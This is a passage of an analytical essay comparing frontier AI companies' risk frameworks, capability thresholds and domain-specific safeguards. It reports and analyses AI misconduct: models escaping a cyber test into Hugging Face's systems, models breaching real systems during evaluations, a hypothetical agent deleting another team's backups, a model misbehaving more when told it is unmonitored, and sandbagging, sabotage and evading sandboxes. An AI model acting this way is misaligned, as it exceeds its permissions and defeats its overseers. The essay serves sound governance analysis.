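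Rankings offer a better defence of premise 2 because they don't depend on where any line is drawn. For the 2026 update, Liu and colleagues tested newer models, re-examined five of the seven areas, and no longer assigned zones in their overview. They also expanded the benchmark of real attacks from 15 environments to 32, so its scores can't be compared with those from 2025. Within the update, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second out of ten models at autonomous attacks but last at persuading another model to change its vote. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly small model from ByteDance, came eighth at attacks and third at changing votes. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.04, practically zero. The laboratory's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, concludes that persuasion seems to scale differently from general capability and so needs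 specialised evaluation.

Even this evidence has limits. The votes were on political questions, and OpenAI forbids the use of its products for political manipulation, so GPT-5.2 may have come last because of that restriction rather than a lack of ability. ByteDance's Doubao had the highest success rate of the ten models at changing votes and the lowest at reversing attitudes, which suggests that the two tests measure rather different things. In the 2025 study, models that were stronger overall also tended to do better at both hacking and persuading people.

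Perhaps the most convincing cases are decisions that companies made using thresholds they had already published. In 2025 OpenAI classed its ChatGPT Agent as High in the biological and chemical domain, and Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of the model's biological capabilities. In the Shanghai tests that summer, no model reached even the warning line for cyber offence. A year later, OpenAI's models broke out of a cyber test and into Hugging Face's systems. Premise 2 is therefore probably true in the modest sense that a model's position in one domain is a poor guide to its position in another. The Shanghai zones don't establish the stronger claim that one domain is closer to catastrophe than another.

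### Premise 3: safeguards differ by domain

A filter for biological questions blocks user requests that look like steps towards a weapon. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space on a server, and the agent finds an administrator's password and deletes another team's backups. The request was legitimate, and a biology filter would not have blocked it or the deletion. To prevent this, the company needed to give the agent narrower permissions, monitor its actions, and require human approval before it deleted anything.

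Google makes the same distinction. For misuse, it lists safeguards such as training the model to refuse, verifying users and moderating accounts. For risks from misalignment and automated AI research, it adds limiting what the model can access, auditing it and training it to have better goals. Google requires a review of misuse safeguards only before an external release, because the misuse it fears would usually come from customers. It reviews misalignment safeguards before high-risk internal use as well, since a model can undermine its developer without being released.

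A safeguard that works in one field may fail even in a neighbouring one. The Shanghai AI Laboratory asked AI models explicitly harmful questions in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 93.3% of the biological questions and 10.4% of the chemical ones, and Claude 4 Sonnet refused 93.6% and 21.8%. The chemical questions may have looked less alarming. On a second pair of question sets, GPT-4o refused more often in chemistry than in biology, 76.4% against 56.0%. These results suggest that a high refusal rate in one field is weak evidence of a high rate in another, so a developer has to test the safeguard in every field where it is supposed to work.

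Liu and colleagues found something similar when they added an explicit safety reminder to the prompts of agents that used outside code. The reminder cut the rate at which Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed to avoid malicious code repositories from 95% to 3%, but Doubao's rate only fell from 88% to 83%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much better at avoiding malicious repositories, but it still reused unsafe tools it had made for itself in 40% of cases, the same rate as before.

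Protecting the model's weights is the best counterexample to premise 3, since a thief who steals them gets every capability at once and can bypass the other safeguards. Google acknowledges that measures against theft are generally useful against both misuse and misalignment. If one strong security measure protects every capability, it seems wasteful to work out which ones are dangerous.

The reply is that the developer still has to decide how strongly to protect the model from theft. Google uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. Google recommends level 2+ for biological and chemical weapons capabilities, partly because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. It also recommends 2+ for cyber capabilities, because it expects automated defences to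 adapt after a leak, and for manipulation, where the harm is slower. It recommends level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research. For one that can fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers, it recommends level 4, because a thief with enough computing power might quickly build something far more dangerous than the stolen model.

These recommendations only partly answer the objection. The recommended security level is the same for all three misuse domains, so a developer that only wanted to choose a security level would gain nothing by telling them apart. Separating the three domains matters for everything other than security, and separating misuse from automated research matters for security too.

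### Premise 4: a capability is easier to test than danger

BioLP-Bench, one of the Shanghai laboratory's biology tests, takes a real laboratory protocol and adds an error that would cause the experiment to fail. The model has to find the error. Human experts find it 38.4% of the time, and in the 2025 study o4-mini found it 45.1% of the time. Someone who doubts this result can rerun the test, or argue that the protocols are too easy or that finding errors on paper is very different from fixing them at the bench. These disagreements are useful because more testing could settle them. It would be much harder to settle whether o4-mini is "dangerous", because two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about that.

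But testers may end up measuring what is convenient rather than what is most worrying. The laboratory left out three biological capabilities because no standardised benchmark existed for them, even though it warned that they could give attackers a qualitatively different level of help: autonomous biological research, the use of a language model with specialised biological software, and the capabilities of large models trained for biology in general. The cyber tests also left out malware generation and advanced social engineering, for lack of time and resources.

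A convenient test can also have a misleading name. Google's threshold for machine learning research is based on how far a model could speed up AI development. The Shanghai category of "uncontrolled AI R&D" sounds similar, but its tests are about deception. The testers told each model either that it was being monitored or that it was not, then compared how often attempts to trick it into harmful answers succeeded. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 13% to 35% when the model was told it was not being monitored. But a model could behave identically in both conditions and still be able to automate most of an AI company's research, so the green result is no evidence that such automation was far off.

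The red lines show the problem most clearly. The study's headline finding is that no model crossed one, but in the detailed chapters on cyber, persuasion and deception, the laboratory concedes that its methods could not properly assess the red lines. For these three areas, the finding means little more than that nobody had a test that could have detected a crossing. The cyber red line, for example, concerns the ability to cause real-world destruction, and the laboratory wanted realistic simulations of critical infrastructure and the judgement of security professionals before deciding whether a model had reached it.

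A defender of premise 4 can fairly say that these omissions are visible only because the laboratory worked from an explicit list. Readers can see which biological capabilities are missing, and someone can build benchmarks for them. A single danger score would have the same gaps, but readers couldn't see them. Developers can also use evidence other than benchmarks. For its thresholds on AI research, Google may look at whether its own development has sped up, which is probably better evidence than any set of test questions.

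This reply handles visibility well, but evaluators may still be tempted to treat a blank as a pass, and the items on the list may not be good proxies. The laboratory cites earlier studies in which language models gave people no significant uplift over the internet alone, even though GPT-4 could answer 60–75% of the questions on a standard test of hazardous knowledge. Measuring the wrong thing precisely would be worse than measuring the right thing roughly. Premise 4 is true of well-chosen capabilities, and choosing them well depends on first tracing the paths to harm.

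### Premise 5: targeted restrictions cost less

In a hypothetical example, testers score three models from 0 to 1 in four domains, with thresholds of 0.8 for cyber, 0.6 for biology, 0.7 for persuasion and 0.7 for autonomy. A regulator could restrict any model whose average score is at least 0.6, restrict any model that crosses any threshold, or require safeguards only in the domains where a model crosses the threshold.

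| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (threshold 0.8) | **0.9** | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Biology (threshold 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.5 | **0.65** |
| Persuasion (threshold 0.7) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Autonomy (threshold 0.7) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Rule on the average | No restriction | No restriction | Whole model restricted |
| Rule on any crossing | Whole model restricted | No restriction | Whole model restricted |
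| Rule by domain | Cyber safeguards | No extra safeguards | Biology safeguards |

The rule based on the average makes the worst mistake. Models A and B have the same average, so the rule treats them alike, even though A is well over the cyber threshold and B is under every threshold. OpenAI's scorecard avoided this mistake by using the highest rating. The averaging rule does catch model C, but only because C is fairly good at everything. It gives the regulator no reason to look at biology in particular, and it would still restrict C if the biology threshold were 0.7, which would leave C under every threshold.

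A rule that flags a model for crossing any threshold correctly flags A and C but not B. However, it gives A and C the same flag. A developer with only that flag can either restrict the whole model or guess which safeguard to add. Adding a biology filter to model A would inconvenience biology students without reducing the hacking risk.

The rule by domain identifies the same two models and also helps the developer choose safeguards for each. For A, the developer might limit help with developing attacks to vetted security professionals and monitor accounts for signs of an intrusion under way. For C, it might filter questions about dangerous pathogens and let verified laboratories apply for fuller answers. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 requests to each model concern attack techniques and 10 concern pathogens (these numbers are also invented). Restricting a whole model would affect all 1,000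 requests, while targeted safeguards would affect only 40 for A and 10 for C.

The rule by domain can also miss risks. Model C is only 0.05 below the thresholds for persuasion and autonomy, and B is 0.1 below the one for biology. If too little elicitation had made every score 0.1 too low, C would also need safeguards for persuasion and autonomy, and B would need them for biology. Because the rule treats each domain separately, it would also miss an attack that combined several of C's middling skills. A developer could address the first problem by acting somewhat below each threshold, as Google does with its "alert thresholds", but would have to test the skills in combination to address the second.

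A more basic objection to premise 5 is that a targeted restriction has little effect on legitimate users only if the developer can separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Many of the 40 requests about attack techniques would come from people defending their own systems, and the restriction would affect them most. A clever user may also be able to get past the filter. Withholding the whole model is crude, but it prevents this because users have no access to the model.

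The usual reply is to rely on a targeted restriction only if it works. Google requires a review of the risk that remains after safeguards, and releases a model externally only if it judges that risk acceptable. Under a rule like this, a developer tries the targeted restriction first and withholds the model if testing shows that people can get around it. How much protection this gives depends on how good the testing is and how much risk the company considers acceptable, and Google judges both itself.

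The reply does not work for models whose weights are public, which made up more than half of the models in both Shanghai studies. Anyone who downloads such a model can bypass its safeguards just as a thief could. If model A's weights were public, its developer could not restrict the 40 requests and leave the other 960 alone. Testing each domain would still show that cyber was the problem, but the developer would again have to make a decision about the whole model, namely whether to publish its weights.

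## Which capabilities are on the lists, and why the lists differ

Testing by domain can only catch dangers that someone has listed. All the main programmes list biological weapons and some form of autonomy, though the forms of autonomy have little in common. Only some programmes list persuasion, and one leading company does not list cyberattacks.

OpenAI has published three lists. The first was in its December 2023 framework, and the second is in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced it in April 2025. The third is in the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents its thresholds in a table, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. The EU's code of practice and the work of the UK AI Security Institute provide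 two public lists to compare with those of the companies.

| Programme | Weapons | Cyber | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Persuasion, including deception | Model autonomy, including self-replication and AI research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological for research only | Cybersecurity | None | AI self-improvement; four other abilities for research only |
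| OpenAI, for regulators, May 2026 | CBRN | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation, without risk tiers | Loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN | Cyber | Harmful manipulation, marked exploratory | AI research; stealth and situational awareness |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological, in two rows | None | None | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research |
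| EU code of practice | CBRN | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chemical and biological | Cyber | Persuasion and emotional reliance | Self-replication and other autonomous skills |

OpenAI's list for regulators has the same four entries as the EU code because the company wrote it partly to comply with the code. A company's list commits it to act when a model crosses a capability threshold. The UK institute tests other organisations' models and has none of its own to release, so its list is closer to a research programme. It also includes work on how well the companies' safeguards withstand attack.

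### Three ways of sorting the same danger

In 2023 OpenAI gave three reasons for dividing its tests into categories. Special training or prompting may bring out a model's ability in one field and not in others, so testers need a separate worst case for each field. Specialists can build the tests for the field they know. Targeted safeguards are also less disruptive. These are good reasons for having categories, but they would support many different sets. To choose its four, OpenAI looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to cross. It said it also grouped some risks together for efficiency and to keep the list short.

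Programmes can sort dangers by the field of harm, by who causes the harm, or by the ability itself, and most lists mix the three. Sorting by field produces entries such as biology and cyber. This suits test writers, because a virologist can judge a laboratory protocol and a security professional can set up a network for the model to attack.

Google groups risks by who causes the harm. One part of its framework covers misuse, which includes CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation, and another covers AI research and misalignment. This grouping suits the people who design safeguards, since misuse and misalignment require different ones. OpenAI's category of AI self-improvement is instead defined by an ability, regardless of who uses it or what harm results. Google also tests general abilities such as reasoning, tool use and scientific understanding, but it treats them as contributors to the other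 risks and sets no separate levels for them.

A single danger can belong in several categories. For example, a list organized by field would count finding unknown flaws in well-defended software as a cyber capability. A list organized by who causes the harm would need two entries for it, one for a criminal who uses the model and one for a model that breaks into a system without being asked to. A list organized by ability might not put it under software knowledge alone, since it may depend as much on being able to work unsupervised for a long time.

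OpenAI uses one category to cover harm from malicious users and harm from the model's own unauthorised actions. *Path to Astra* (2026), on the model that became OpenAI's first to be rated Critical for cyber, requires safeguards against both. OpenAI's 2025 framework had already gone some way towards this. A model rated High for cyber needs misuse safeguards before external release and misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use.

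Google lists cyber capability only under misuse. If one of its models broke into a server unprompted, the relevant entry would be the one for stealth and situational awareness. But a model might be very good at breaking into other people's servers and poor at hiding from its own developer, in which case neither entry might cover the break-in. That depends on how broadly Google interprets "undermining human control".

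### Where autonomy ends up

Autonomy is the hardest capability to place, partly because the word can cover very different abilities, as OpenAI's 2023 category of model autonomy did. A model was rated medium if it could chain together a variety of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server or completing a paid job on the freelance site Fiverr. To be rated high, it had to do open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase. Any one of three abilities was enough for a critical rating: surviving and copying itself at a profit with minimal instruction, escaping from OpenAI's security, or doing AI research with no human help. A model that could run a research programme but couldn't pay for its own server would therefore have had the same rating as a mediocre engineer that could support itself through freelance work.

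In April 2025 OpenAI split the category. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy (carrying out something like a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction) and autonomous replication and adaptation became subjects for research. OpenAI said that self-improvement needs different tests and poses a distinct risk, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that people would find hard to track. It did not think its threat models for the other two were mature enough yet.

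Google also singles out AI research, for a similar reason. A model that greatly speeds up AI development could make every other risk harder to manage, whether the harm comes from a terrorist or from the model itself. Google therefore treats this ability as a risk factor in several paths to harm.

One of Anthropic's two relevant rows covers automated research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess and partly because it could quickly bring on all the other threats.

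Anthropic's other row, for sabotage, is unusual because it covers how a system is used as well as what it can do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The same model could be below this threshold in a chat window and above it when an AI company uses it to help train its successor. Anthropic's most immediate concern is about AI companies, where a model might manipulate how later models are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. This concern is sensible, but evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold just by testing it, because they also need to know how the company uses it.

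Regulators start from the outcome. For regulators, OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes a model evading its developer's or user's control, or acting independently in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. Because these are outcomes rather than abilities, OpenAI had to build its tiers from things it can test, such as how long a model can work alone and how well it can deceive a monitor. It calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement.

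The differences matter most for a model that is good at one kind of autonomy and bad at the others. Suppose a model can rent a server, copy itself there and earn enough to pay the bill, but is a poor AI researcher and cannot hide what it is doing. In 2023, OpenAI would have rated it critical and stopped developing it unless safeguards brought the rating down. Under the 2025 framework, the model would not cross any threshold, although OpenAI might respond by making replication a Tracked Category. Google has no level for self-replication. Anthropic has no row for it either, since it turned its original threshold into a checkpoint in 2024. In OpenAI's tiers for regulators, acquiring resources against active countermeasures is an example of the top tier, but a model in that tier must also outperform the world's leading experts and be stealthy enough to defeat monitoring.

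Self-replication was one of the first things ARC Evals tested for, but it has nearly disappeared as a trigger. The change is defensible because a copy of a model on a rented server does little damage unless it can do something harmful there, and the other categories are supposed to catch the harmful skill. OpenAI's definition of the research category follows this logic, covering only severe harm that a replicating model could cause without using a capability tracked in another category. But a copy outside its developer's reach also runs without the developer's filters and monitoring, so replication could make a middling skill in another domain more dangerous than was assumed when that domain's threshold was set.

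### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is the only one of these companies with an explicit test for what goes on its main list. Under its 2025 framework, a capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.

Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.

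A capability counts as severe if there is a plausible threat model in which it leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

An outcome is net new if it could not have been achieved with the tools of about 2021, at least not at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of actor.

Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

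Cyber capability meets these criteria fairly well. In the path to catastrophe that OpenAI describes, a single actor uses the model to find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software, including military and industrial systems. Cyber capability is easier to measure than most others, because an attack on a test machine either gives the attacker control or does not. The harm from an attack on a hospital or a power grid is immediate, even if engineers later restore the systems.

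Cyber meets the net-new criterion because an old outcome counts as new if AI changes its scale, its cost or who can achieve it. This is the criterion cyber meets least obviously, since states and criminals were breaking into networks long before 2021. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber is mostly about this kind of change, as it covers models that remove the bottlenecks to carrying out familiar kinds of attack in much larger numbers.

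OpenAI left persuasion off its list. In its explanation, OpenAI mentions its definition of severe harm and adds that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it does not say which of the five criteria they fail, and they do not fail all of them.

Persuasion seems to meet the plausibility criterion. In 2023 OpenAI described a model that could dramatically affect elections and, at the critical level, one that could talk almost anyone into acting against their natural interest. Persuasion also meets the net-new criterion if we interpret it the same way that allows cyber to meet it. OpenAI argued in 2023 that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, and that a model could supply it at almost no cost.

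It is more doubtful whether the risk can be measured. Researchers can measure a change of opinion, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did with thousands of participants. But OpenAI requires an evaluation that closely tracks the potential for severe harm, and there is no known way to estimate the chance of a stolen election from a one-point shift on a ten-point scale. Speed is also a problem, because a campaign of manipulation usually takes time, and journalists, opponents and friends can answer it. An election result, however, is hard to undo once a government has taken office.

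Whether persuasion meets the severity criterion depends on what counts as harm. A manipulated election might cause no deaths and no quantifiable economic damage, in which case it would fail the criterion however much it harmed democracy. Incitement to mass violence could meet it. The severity threshold does not explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion, because it has barely changed. In 2023, when persuasion was on the list, OpenAI already defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to "many individuals". The added criteria of measurability and speed therefore seem more likely to have ruled persuasion out.

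OpenAI applies the criteria less strictly to AI self-improvement. Faster research harms nobody by itself, and OpenAI describes the eventual consequences as hard to predict. A critic could fairly ask why indirect harm should count for self-improvement but not for persuasion. OpenAI would probably answer that runaway self-improvement could outpace the company's ability to notice and reduce every other risk, whereas persuasion leaves that ability mostly intact. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which indirect harms matter, and the five criteria do not settle that.

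### Research Categories

A capability that fails the criteria can still become a Research Category if OpenAI thinks it might contribute to severe harm and wants to study it further. The company commits to developing threat models and tests for these capabilities, and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The five Research Categories are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

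Some capabilities are left off OpenAI's main list because the company cannot yet measure the danger properly. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Much of the expertise needed to build one is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk on its own. A would-be builder also faces physical barriers, such as getting hold of fissile material. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks but not nuclear weapons, though nuclear weapons are no less deadly. A place on the main list depends on what a company can test as well as how bad the harm would be.

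Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are on the research list because they could make the tests and protections for every other capability unreliable. A model that hides its skill at biology might pass a biology evaluation that it should fail. In that case, OpenAI plans to find a way to elicit the hidden performance or assume a cautious upper estimate of it. OpenAI would also require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that has High or Critical capabilities in a Tracked Category and can work autonomously over long periods. These research findings change what the company does mainly when a model is already dangerous in some other way.

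In 2023, OpenAI's persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. Social engineering is now part of the definition of long-range autonomy, and deception falls under undermining safeguards. The only part OpenAI removed entirely was persuasion of the public.

### Persuasion: dropped by one company, added by another

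OpenAI did not make public persuasion a Research Category, evidently because it thought the framework was the wrong tool for that risk. If immature measurement had been the only problem, persuasion would naturally have gone on the research list, as self-replication did.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company would handle persuasion risks outside the framework. OpenAI restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, sets rules for its models' behaviour, and investigates misuse, including influence operations. The framework adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and cites as examples OpenAI's work on technical standards for showing where content came from and its support for state laws on the subject.

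A ban on political manipulation is a poor reason to stop measuring the capability. OpenAI also forbids people to make biological weapons with its models, and it still tests how much the models could help, because some users will break the rules. A better argument for relying on monitoring instead is that an influence operation shows up in the pattern of use, such as hundreds of accounts pushing the same story, which a test before release cannot reveal. A persuasive paragraph looks much the same whether a charity or a foreign intelligence service asked for it. This is a good case for monitoring but a less convincing one for monitoring alone, since the company would still want to know before release whether a new model was far more persuasive than the last one. Monitoring also doesn't help once a model's weights are public.

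Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in harm on a severe scale. Google chose the domains in its framework because early research suggested that they were the most likely sources of significant or severe risks. It acknowledges that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and says the threshold is exploratory and may change substantially.

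Google and OpenAI therefore agree more than their lists suggest. Both think the science is immature and that society has defences against manipulation that it lacks against a pathogen. For these reasons, Google set a provisional threshold with lighter security, while OpenAI chose to deal with manipulation outside its list. Google's choice at least obliges it to keep checking whether a model has reached the threshold. But the threshold depends on "identified high stakes contexts", and whoever identifies those contexts has a lot of discretion, so the obligation may be weak.

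OpenAI put manipulation back on a list in May 2026 to comply with regulation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's law and the EU code, and defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no such category, so the entry comes from the EU code. The document also uses a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, close to the one in California's law.

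OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyber, CBRN and loss of control, and gives each three tiers. It gives manipulation no tiers, so there is no stated level of manipulative ability at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back. It repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The company has therefore accepted manipulation as a legal category without changing its view of how to handle it.

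### Cyber: rated Critical by one company, missing from another's table

Cyber has been on all three of OpenAI's lists. Besides direct damage, the 2025 framework gives a reason for including it that applies to any AI company. A model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce all the other risks. The Hugging Face break-in made this much less hypothetical.

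Anthropic's table has no row for cyber. Its 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but set no formal threshold. Anthropic does not explain the omission in the current policy's table or introduction, though the introduction suggests two possible reasons. First, the company wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Second, it uses "catastrophic risk" for things like existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A wave of ransomware could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and so count as severe for OpenAI, without approaching that level of harm.

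A higher bar cannot fully explain the difference, because a simultaneous attack on several countries' power grids would presumably meet it. Anthropic may think such attacks are unlikely, or expect defenders to benefit from the same models, but these are guesses.

Other rows cover some of the danger. For example, a model that broke into Anthropic's own systems to change how its successor was trained would count as sabotage. But none of the four rows covers a criminal or a government using the model to attack somebody else, which is the most familiar cyber threat. Anthropic can still discuss that threat in its Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, and it may still run cyber tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* mentions that Anthropic found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. Without a row for this threat,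 however, Anthropic has not said in advance what level of cyber capability would call for stronger protection against misuse, so outsiders cannot hold it to one.

OpenAI's list may change. On August 18, 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. Axios reported this as a rewrite, needed because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework. At the end of September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December 2026, so the April 2025 categories are probably still in force.

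Some of the safeguards that OpenAI wants to bring together apply regardless of those categories. Since the summer, it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, in any domain, for models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It added further monitoring for Astra because of that model's cyber skills. The September guidelines also call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If the rewrite keeps these rules, the basic precautions will depend on a model's overall capability, with further safeguards added according to the categories.

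## Capability thresholds: how they are worded, tested and acted on

A company that lists biology as a risk area commits to testing its models for biological capabilities. Almost every model has some biological knowledge, so the company also has to say what level of capability it considers dangerous. A capability threshold is a sentence or two that defines this level. The company relies on that wording to decide which tests to run, how to read the results and what to do about them, but the wording usually leaves much open to interpretation.

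### The elements of a threshold

A complete threshold would specify five elements: the actor, the task, the baseline, the severity of the harm and the model's autonomy (how much it does without a person). Changing any one of them can change whether a model meets the threshold. For example, a model might guide a first-year student through a procedure but teach a virologist nothing. It might also seem very useful compared with the search engines of 2021 but useless compared with a free chatbot from last year.

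OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a threshold for help with known kinds of biological weapon. The table breaks each one into its elements, with a row for the amount of help.

| Element | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 | Anthropic: non-novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Individuals or groups with, for example, undergraduate science degrees |
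| Task | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Vague: "reference scenarios" | Creating or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, and deploying it |
| Amount of help | Vague: "meaningful" | Vague: "uplift" | Vague: "significantly help" |
| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI | Not stated |
| Severity | Not stated in the threshold itself | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
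| Autonomy | None needed, since the model assists a person | None needed | None needed |

None of the companies specifies how large an improvement must be to count as "meaningful" or "significant". It could be a rise in a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, or from 1% to 50%. The companies decide this later, when they choose pass marks for particular tests, and a pass mark is much easier to change than a published policy.

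Google describes the actors in its threshold by their resources, while the other two companies describe them by their training. A skilled virologist with no money is a low-resourced actor under Google's threshold but not a novice under OpenAI's, so a model that helped only such people might reach Google's threshold but not OpenAI's.

OpenAI and Google measure how much a model helps people compared with what they could do without modern AI. If a company compared each model only with the one before it, many small increases could add up to a dangerous capability without any single increase crossing the threshold. But nobody can run the comparison properly, because a control group in 2026 uses the internet of 2026, which is full of AI-written answers, rather than the internet of 2021. Anthropic gives no baseline for known weapons, though its threshold for new ones uses the best models of 2023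 as the baseline.

If Google uses the phrase "additional expected harm" in its statistical sense, testing a model is not enough to determine whether it has reached the threshold, because the answer also depends on how many attacks people attempt. In statistics, the additional expected harm would be the number of attempts, times the rise in the chance of success, times the harm from each success. Suppose a model raises a plotter's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack kills 5,000 people (these numbers are invented). With ten attempts a year, the additional expected harm is 10 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 1,000 deaths a year, but with one attempt it is 100.

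The thresholds for new weapons are higher. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A. A model is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can engineer or synthesize a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. No other condition in these biology thresholds concerns autonomy.

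Anthropic reworded its threshold for new weapons in May 2026 to match the feared threat more closely. The threshold now concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top programmes. A model reaches it if that team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon, from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The new wording is unusually specific, which makes the threshold easier to understand but not much easier to test, since nobody can safely run the experiment it describes.

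OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical, while Anthropic has none. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets by itself, or by automatically finding flaws that are useful in real operations and turning them into attacks. A model is Critical if, "without human intervention", it can produce zero-day exploits of every degree of severity for many critical systems that are in real use and hardened against attack. Zero-day exploits are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

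This wording is clear about the task and, at the Critical level, about autonomy. It doesn't specify an actor, which makes sense for a model that may need a person only to set the goal. But "many" and "hardened" are vague. OpenAI does not say how many systems a model must break or which protections must be switched on, and almost all serious software has some protections.

Google's cyber threshold is worded much more loosely. A model reaches it by providing enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The threshold does not specify the actor, the kind of target or the degree of autonomy. Google's evaluators can therefore respond to a kind of attack that nobody foresaw, but an outsider would struggle to show that one of their findings was wrong.

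### The hard case: automated AI research

A model can automate AI research without an attacker or a victim, and any harm would come later. The companies therefore compare the model with their own researchers or their own rate of progress.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google has one level for when AI has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates, and another for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at roughly comparable cost.

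Anthropic also has two tests, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, for example, a model that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would count, but one that cost more would not.

The second test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, with automated research plausibly a major cause. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the speed would fit two normal years of progress into one, and because the gains multiply, the increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9). If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic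 progress in one.

Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the input does not necessarily double the progress. Even if doubling productivity did double the pace of algorithmic progress, the total gain in a year would be 3 × 9 = 27 times, which is only one and a half times the normal rate.

Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would have expected without significant AI contributions to research, and twice as fast as the fastest such progress it has seen over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to lead to even faster acceleration if it continues.

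Anthropic changed this threshold twice in 2026. On April 2 it revised how it would apply the threshold, to reflect its intentions better. On July 8 it decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, a chip shortage might have halved the rate of progress if AI doing research had not made up the difference. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic excluded this case because the two effects might keep cancelling out and progress might never speed up.

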